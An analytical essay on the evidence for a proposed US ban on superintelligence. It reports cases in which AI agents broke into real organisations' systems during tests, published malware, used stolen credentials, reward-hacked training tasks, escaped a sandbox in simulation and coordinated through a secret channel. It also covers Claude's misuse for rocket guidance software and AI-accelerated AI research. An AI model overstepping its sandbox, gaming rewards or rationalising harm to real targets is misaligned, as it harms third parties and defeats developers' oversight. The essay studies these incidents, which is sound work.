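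### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left the connection open, so the agents did not have to escape from it.

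The four cases involved four models, and each model responded differently to signs that its target was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise anyway, and took data from it.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so that it was available, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
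- **An unreleased research model** broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It withdrew that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed the incidents on the open connection and on two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness about possible harm.

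The company reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with the evidence changed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. If that belief was driving its actions, clearer signs that the network was real should have made it stop. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it usually continued, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Similar reruns also made the research model's decision to stop less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of them.

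Anthropic found no attempt in the four cases to hide what the models had done, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. In a separate incident, agents run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, took unauthorised action against real people and organizations during a test in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. Most of the behavior came from Mythos 5, and AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

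Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the break-in on August 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, it blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Willison noted on his blog that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

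Sanders and Casar did not mention Google in their September 3 press release, but they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to AI "escaping human control" and hacking into other companies' systems. All three had admitted to the hacking, but the word "escaping" fits only OpenAI well. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguished OpenAI's agents, which broke through a barrier, from the models at Anthropic and Meta, which had internet access because of configuration errors. A simple network check might have prevented the Anthropic and Meta cases. Still, Anthropic's later findings partly support Sanders and Casar, because a well-behaved model would have stopped when it saw that its target was real.

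### How training contributed

Both companies traced some of this behavior to training. Developers train an agent partly by giving it tasks and rewarding success, and if the easiest way to succeed is to cheat, the agent learns to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI described a training task in which an agent had to recreate a hidden program. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later found that such cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

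Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

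A pause might give companies enough time to fix bad training tasks, but Anthropic did not think those tasks were the whole problem. It found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it admitted that its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. It also said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. These findings are a better argument for a pause than the break-ins alone, because they suggest that companies do not yet know how to train the behavior out reliably.

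### How common such incidents are

Nobody can calculate a general rate from these cases. In the British test, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ so much because the British figure covers repeated attempts at one challenge with the internet deliberately available, while Anthropic searched a much larger group of tests in which Claude might have found a connection.

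Neither figure measures how often an agent would break into a system while doing ordinary office work. All these agents had instructions to hack, and they ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could reduce its model's tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got out, so one firm's mistakes may explain several of the cases.

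There may be more incidents that nobody has found. Two of the organizations that Claude attacked had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic learned of the January incident only in August. Companies found most of the known incidents because they went looking after OpenAI's disclosure.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. So greater ability does not always make a model less obedient. But 30% is still high, and the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to the real world.

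Sanders and Casar's case depends on a prediction about systems far more capable than these agents, and the July investigators did not attempt one. They had agreed with OpenAI to leave out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but that was her own judgment, not a finding of the investigation. A more capable agent might hide its actions much better, but it might also have noticed that the scorer didn't exist and never attacked Hugging Face.

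### Casar's letters and the California lawsuit

On August 10, before he and Sanders announced the bill, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to press them for information. *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) summarises the letter to OpenAI. The members demanded the logs of the July incident and asked more than 23 questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had warned the company, and when it could have stopped the attack.

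Both companies replied, and on September 2 Casar told them their answers were insufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Neither had released its logs. He was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and said Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions. In particular, it had not said how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. He gave both companies until September 15 to respond.

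His complaint about scope was fair. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues gave a longer official period, starting on June 26, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Either way, the investigation left out the first message boards in May and the intrusion of July 19. It also didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of why staff let the test continue in June.

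Anthropic partly met Casar's demands later in September. It released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but still had not published the logs of the other cases. It said it had scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four it knew about. It also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with broader access than OpenAI had allowed, including access to employees and to records from outside the dates of the incidents.

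California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The June 27 alert could matter a great deal to that claim, because OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board to move through the company's network two weeks before other agents did the same and broke into Hugging Face.

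## Warnings from AI researchers and company heads

After describing the July break-in in his newsletter, Sanders quoted six warnings, from the writer Dwarkesh Patel, the investigator Ajeya Cotra, OpenAI, Dario Amodei, a letter by employees of AI companies, and Elon Musk. The first three were reactions to the break-in, so they add opinions about it but no new evidence. The other three were about AI in general.

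Sanders did not tell readers that Amodei, Musk, OpenAI and the letter's signatories all favored something milder than a ban.

### Amodei's essay

Sanders took Amodei's remark that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control" from *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January. Amodei was answering people who think an AI model would never do anything dangerous unprompted, because its makers train it to follow instructions. He replied that models had already shown deception, blackmail, and cheating by hacking the software around them.

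He then rejected the opposite view, that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power and destroy humanity. He thought its supporters had mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his experience, models do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. They pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, and some of these could be persistent and destructive. He called this a real risk but thought the odds of overcoming it were good.

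Amodei supports Sanders's claim that companies cannot fully control their current systems, but not the claim that anything smarter than people would escape. The case for a permanent ban depends on the second claim.

Amodei's recommendations are even further from the bill. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company stopped, he argued, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their models and what goes wrong. He also wanted to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to be careful. The bill also mentions export controls, but as a way to prevent superintelligence anywhere, while Amodei wanted them so that democracies could build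 powerful AI first.

This is a convenient position for the head of an AI company, but Amodei did say that much stricter action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By August, AI agents from OpenAI and from his own company had broken into other organizations' computers. Sanders could reasonably have argued that these break-ins were the evidence Amodei had asked for.

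Amodei became somewhat more open to a slowdown. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries did the same, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. It also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Both men's support depended on other countries acting too, whereas the bill's pause would begin in the United States whatever other countries did.

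### The July letter

Sanders attributed the next warning to "more than 1000 scientists at the top AI companies". It comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement released on July 28. A copy of the signatory list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

Sanders's number was therefore correct, but his term "scientists" was too narrow. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the signatories as employees, including senior executives. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and the startup Thinking Machines.

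Sanders quoted the second half of a sentence about "a real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". In the first half, the signatories said it was hard to predict how much automating AI research would speed up AI progress. They were warning about what might happen through recursive self-improvement, but Sanders presented the line as evidence that companies cannot control the technology they already have.

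The signatories asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", in a sentence Reece (2026) quoted on his blog. OpenAI put the need further off in its response, saying the world would need to slow the pace "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

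Sanders had described the request more accurately in August, when he wrote in his letter to the three chief executives that their top scientists had called for "a pause button". Someone can want the option to pause and still think it is too early to use it. Some signatories may privately want a pause now, but their signatures don't show that.

The letter supports the inclusion of automated AI research in the bill's list of precursor characteristics quite well, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the ban. More than a thousand people who work at these companies, some of them in charge of the research, have said that automating AI research is where they might lose control. Casar later made automated AI research the subject of his "skinny bill".

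### Musk's prediction

Musk said it was "unlikely" that humans would still be in control in ten years, but he said it cheerfully. He had just predicted "an age of amazing abundance", provided there was no third world war, and called this a message of optimism. When the interviewer asked whether he was sure, he answered that AI would surpass humans by more than humans surpass chimpanzees, and that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge. The interviewer remarked that Musk seemed very relaxed for someone who had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%.

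Musk supports Sanders's third premise, that people could not control something much smarter than themselves, more directly than Amodei does. But the support is weak because it rests on an analogy to chimpanzees and humans, and chimpanzees did not design, train or test humans before releasing them. Sanders's argument also depends on loss of control being a disaster, which Musk didn't think it would be.

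Musk's proposals have varied. In March 2023 he was the most prominent signatory of a letter that called for a six-month pause. CBS News reported that he was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. In December 2025 he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to the March release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In July 2026 he wanted rival companies to review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

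Citing Musk is awkward for Sanders, who told the Senate in December that the country should not have to rely on the honesty of Musk and other AI billionaires. Sanders could fairly reply that people usually give more weight to an admission that could hurt the person making it, and that an AI developer who says humans will lose control is not obviously helping himself. Critics on the left dispute that such remarks hurt AI companies.

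### Cotra and Patel

Sanders quoted Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, as saying that it seemed to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how closely the incident resembled a takeover, and she gave no probability that one would happen.

There is no agreed way to measure how closely the July incident resembled an AI takeover. The agents organized themselves in secret and broke into another company's computers, which a takeover would probably require. But they were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. If the hard part of a takeover is coordination and hacking, the agents had come a long way toward one, but if it is wanting power in the first place, or keeping it after people notice, they had barely started.

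Cotra also expected "extremely rapid advances in capabilities" over the following six months, into early 2027, and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said the agents had formed "a secret communication channel" and organized hierarchies, and that many "knowingly and strategically sacrificed themselves". He is well informed but did not investigate the incident, so his summary is no better evidence than the investigators' report. It is also more dramatic than the report, since the agents sacrificed only their chance of passing a test. Neither Patel nor Cotra proposed a policy in the lines Sanders quoted.

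### The employees who want the ban

Some people inside the industry do support the bill. Cappelletti named two of the employees who endorsed it, and they gave rather different reasons.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He objected to the gamble without saying that disaster was likely, and his objection would make sense even if the odds were good, as Amodei believes they are. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, made the much stronger claim that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin. Even so, he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's ban is permanent.

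These endorsements are better evidence of support for a ban than any of the newsletter's six quotations, because both men knew what the bill proposed and backed it. The bill would outlaw work their employers are racing to do, so they had little to gain professionally. But neither runs a company or a research division, and people of that rank signed the milder July letter.

Lists of the bill's backers sometimes include people who signed an older statement against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized that statement in October 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories wanted a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus"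 that people can develop superintelligence safely and controllably.

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement signed almost a year before the bill existed, and they agreed to less than it proposes. The prohibition they supported could end if scientists solved the problem of control, whereas the bill's would not. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so systems with only a precursor characteristic would not have counted. A signatory could want that prohibition and still oppose prison terms, a new federal department, or a pause on today's models. Bannon attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September 2026, but his attendance does not show that he endorsed the bill.

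The heads of the largest AI companies did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* relayed a list of notable people who had not signed, including Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei did sign the 2026 request for an option to slow down.

### The promises to stop

Sanders and Casar also quoted the companies' own commitments. The August letter from Sanders gives the fullest wording.

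| Company | What it promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Its ability to scale up its models outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures |
| Meta, 2025 | To "stop development" | It finds that a model has reached its "critical risk threshold" and that it cannot reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | To "halt further development" until it has strong safeguards | Its models' capabilities reach a "critical" threshold |

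A company breaks such a promise only if the condition is met and it continues anyway. Each company wrote its own condition and decides whether a model has met it. Anthropic's "and/or" gives it particularly wide latitude, because it could keep its promise by delaying a release while still training larger models.

Sanders told the three chief executives that the moment had come. He cited the break-ins, the creation of new viruses, and the CIA director's description of AI models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". These are reasons for alarm, but none is a test of a particular model against a company's threshold.

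Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model is critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. It is hard to tell whether the July agents met this definition. They came close to the second criterion, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But they had found working credentials that someone had leaked online, so the attack does not prove that they could defeat a strong defense. An outside evaluator with access to the models might be able to decide, but OpenAI currently makes that decision itself.

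The sponsors could also have argued that the promises are weak because competition can override them. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that it would help nobody if one careful company stopped while its rivals carried on. It had therefore already withdrawn the 2023 commitment when Sanders asked Amodei to stand by it. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law binding every American company would relieve this competitive pressure. That is a better argument for legislation than the claim that the companies broke their word, which depends on thresholds that nobody outside the companies has measured.

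The sponsors' charge that none of the three companies had taken "meaningful steps" is also hard to check, because Sen. Bernie Sanders's office did not say what would count as a meaningful step. As evidence, the office said the companies were racing to develop more advanced AI, but Meta's and OpenAI's promises allow that until a model reaches the critical threshold.

### Are the warnings advertising?

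Some critics object that such warnings are "criti-hype", which works as advertising for AI no matter who makes them. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined the word in 2021, according to Leigh Phillips in Jacobin. The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" that technology executives had played for more than a decade.

Other critics think the danger is technically impossible. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as elaborate autocomplete that pieces together patterns of words without understanding them. Nathan Robinson, a magazine publisher, asked how AI would kill everyone.

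A related complaint is that extreme scenarios distract people from current harms. *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes this objection to both utopian and frightening predictions. The objection can hold even if the warnings are sincere and correct, because public attention is limited.

Phillips accepts that the suspicion is reasonable, because Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom from overpopulation or the Y2K computer bug failed. But he points out that the wolf is real in the story of the boy who cried wolf. False alarms make people slower to react to a true one, so he thinks the sensible response is to examine the evidence each time and be willing to change one's mind.

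He also cites people who had little reason to advertise. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he had signed the July letter because he agreed with it, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that some people talk about ulterior motives because the alternative is too disturbing.

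The advertising theory fits Musk, who called for a pause while starting a company. It is a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up his job, or for Cerón Uribe, who endorsed a bill that could send people at his own company to prison. It also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Those reports may have impressed some investors, but they also exposed the companies to lawsuits.

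The argument about autocomplete is less convincing than it used to be. An AI agent can issue commands that a computer carries out, so it can break into a system whether or not it understands anything in a philosophical sense. Robinson's question is better, and Sanders does not really answer it. Amodei partly answers it by saying that a powerful AI system could take over existing robots, manipulate people, or pay them to do what it wanted. That explains how software could act in the physical world, but it falls well short of explaining how everyone would die.

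### How far expert opinion goes

The newsletter quoted people who were alarmed, and people sign a letter because they agree with it, so their views may not be representative, even if they are sincere. A survey of the whole profession is a better guide. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was about 5%. About two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

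Concern about extinction is fairly common among AI researchers. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is above the median but far from unusual, though it covers only a single decade. A minority share Scholz's belief that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. The surveyed researchers largely agreed that work on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They answered nearly three years before the Hugging Face attack, so the figures may well have changed since.

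Experts' testimony is most reliable about things they have seen. Amodei knows how Anthropic's models behave in tests, and OpenAI's staff know that their agents got around the company's controls. When several competing companies report the same kind of failure, outsiders have good reason to believe that current control methods are imperfect, which supports stricter oversight and perhaps a pause.

Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so experts who predict how one would behave are extrapolating from much weaker models. Experts who know those models equally well reach very different conclusions. A thousand signatures on a one-sentence statement show that the worry is widespread in the industry, but they are not independent pieces of evidence that it is correct.

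Expertise also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Cerón Uribe and Amodei both think superintelligence could go very well or very badly, but Cerón Uribe wants to ban it and Amodei wants to build it carefully. Much of their disagreement is about whether a few companies may take that risk on everyone's behalf. By Sanders's own principle, the public should make that decision, so neither Amodei's opposition to stopping nor Cerón Uribe's support for the ban should count for much more than any other citizen's view.

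## Demonstrations of dangerous abilities: viruses, weapons and AI research

Between them, Sanders and Casar also cited three things that AI had recently helped people do: create new viruses, develop a guided rocket, and build better AI. Unlike with a warning, outsiders can examine what happened in a demonstration. It proves that something is possible under the conditions of that trial. The case for a ban also depends heavily on how likely anyone is to repeat it elsewhere and how much harm would follow, which a demonstration doesn't establish.

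### Viruses that infect bacteria

Sanders and Casar's press release presented the new viruses as proof of a bioweapons danger. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reported that they saw the news as a sign that AI had already gone too far. Sanders was a little more careful in his September speech, published by In These Times, where he said that "in the wrong hands" the ability to create such viruses could lead to tens of millions of deaths.

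The viruses came from a study that the journal Science published on August 6, 2026. Its authors work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organization in California. They had posted an early version in September 2025, according to the reference list of *PhageBench* (2026), so the work was less recent than it sounded in Sanders's speech. He was right that the viruses were new, but in that passage he did not mention that they can infect only bacteria.

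Zimmer (2026) described the study in The New York Times. The researchers used Evo, an AI model that works a little like ChatGPT but writes DNA sequences instead of sentences. They trained it on genetic data from across the living world, then trained it further on the well-studied virus ΦX174 and about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo produced about 700,000 candidate genomes, or complete sets of genetic instructions.

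Human researchers then picked the most promising candidates, made 285 of them as DNA and tested them in bacteria. Sixteen produced working viruses, and the other 94% or so failed. Some of the 16 multiplied faster than ΦX174. Scientific American reported that the new viruses can kill bacteria that resist antibiotics, which is one reason scientists want them. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist who did not take part, told Zimmer that the new viruses were still very similar to natural ones and relied on the same biology.

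Designing a new human pathogen would be a much larger step. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which a new AI-designed human pathogen worked in the laboratory. They also noted that a new genetic sequence is not dangerous just because it is new. To cause a pandemic, a virus would have to reproduce well in people, spread between them and make them seriously ill, and the bacterial study tested none of this.

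As a precaution, Evo's creators left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Zimmer reported that Evo therefore cannot write genomes that would threaten people. The precaution was voluntary, and other developers might not take it. According to Chan and colleagues, another team later gave Evo's successor some of the missing knowledge through further training, although the ability it gained was modest.

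Laboratory skill is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues described a randomized trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' ability to complete laboratory tasks. AI helped beginners much more with computer tasks. In a 2026 study, those using AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory result may be out of date, since models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Some researchers also argue that such trials understate the risk.

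A severe pandemic could realistically kill tens of millions of people, as the 1918 influenza did. But nobody can estimate from sixteen bacterial viruses how likely AI is to cause one.

The study is better evidence that the rules have fallen behind. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) quotes two health security experts, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who wrote in the same issue of Science that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not." A new federal policy restricts experiments that make biological agents more harmful, but the National Institutes of Health told the Times that it generally does not prohibit designing viruses on a computer.

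The Sanders–Casar bill might fill part of that gap, because it lists help with designing biological weapons as a precursor characteristic. But Evo works only with genetic sequences and is far from superintelligence. Chan and colleagues prefer safeguards at several points, including at companies that make DNA to order, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Lawmakers could adopt that plan without banning superintelligence.

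### The rocket in Yemen

Sanders also told the September audience that the Houthis "were able to use Claude to test-fire a guided rocket". The story came from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic had published five days earlier. It describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programs.

The group used Claude in place of human software engineers. Claude helped write and test guidance software, which steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them different jobs.

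The group did test-fire a rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why. Anthropic had no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Sanders left out the failure, and his wording could suggest that Claude had some part in the launch itself.

Sanders also stated as fact that the group was the Houthis, whom Anthropic never named. This is a reasonable guess, because the Houthis control much of northern Yemen. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) called the users "a group in Yemen" and mentioned the Houthis as background, while Harisi's *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (2026) made the connection in its headline.

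It is hard to tell how much difference Claude made. Anthropic said that the users in its weapons-development cases already had the relevant expertise and hardware, and that it could see only a limited part of the Yemeni program. The group might have written the same software without AI, but more slowly. It had also built simulation tools that did not need Claude, so its work could continue even if Anthropic banned its accounts.

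Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, which acted against their developer's wishes, Claude did not act against its users' wishes here. The users hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The case supports the sponsors' claim that companies cannot fully control their products, in the sense that they cannot fully control what customers do with them. It is not evidence about whether a superintelligent system would escape.

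The bill is also a poor fit for this problem. Its precursor characteristic on weapons covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, not guided rockets. The group did not use Anthropic's most capable models, so it would still have had the same help under a ban on superintelligence, unless the models it used were illegal for another reason, such as an ability to hack.

**Anthropic's biological cases**, in the same publication, are closer to what the sponsors feared than the rocket or the bacterial viruses. The company described five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons, including one researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. It did not accuse these scientists of intending harm. Its safeguards had limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.

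Anthropic also said its tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. This supports the sponsors' warning about bioweapons better than the study they cited, although Anthropic added that a test of a model's ability cannot show whether anyone would use that ability to build a weapon.

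### AI that helps to build AI

In the September press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", a line Reason quoted. This claim is directly relevant to superintelligence, because building it would take AI research.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each AI model would do more of the work on its successor than the last one did. But researchers use up the easy improvements first, and they need computing power to test new ideas. If AI's contribution grows faster than these obstacles, each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. Otherwise, progress levels off. A company can therefore automate much of its research without setting off a runaway loop.

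The best evidence came two months after the press release. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

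METR's measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into a single score. METR compared how quickly that score rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) gave the main results:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
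| Calculation including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a simple claim that progress has doubled. METR suggested that it could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The measure also covers only well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Much of research is harder to grade, including the choice of which question to study.

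METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace went from one unit to two, AI would have added about 0.8 of the extra unit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgments because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's staff saw the evidence and took no payment for the work, so their conclusion is more credible than the company's own word. But they wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

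The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the speedup was a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

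### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling implies a much larger increase for the researchers themselves. She did not work on her METR colleagues' assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments, which matter about equally in the simple model Cotra used. In that model, a threefold speed-up with no extra computing power needs nine times as much labor (three squared). Cotra allowed for a range of four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find,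 and called it very uncertain.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress at Anthropic is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the same arithmetic gives a labor speed-up of a little over three times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a benefit of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people don't always judge their own productivity well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produced and called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

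Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's measurement does not establish that it will compound, because it covers only one company over about a year, and research can double in speed once and then run short of computing power or good ideas. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the sponsors have good reason to treat the possibility as urgent.

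The sponsors' word "automate" overstates the evidence if it means AI can do the whole job. At Anthropic, AI writes much of the code while engineers direct and review it. The word also appears in the bill's list of banned capacities, so the sponsors' description would make today's models illegal, as Schlangen pointed out in Reason. This did not seem to trouble Casar, who posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate.

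## Forecasts and data on unemployment and surveillance

AI that is already on sale could cause mass unemployment and mass surveillance, the first two risks Casar lists. This makes them more believable than an escaped superintelligence, but harder to use as arguments for banning superintelligence.

### Where the job forecasts come from

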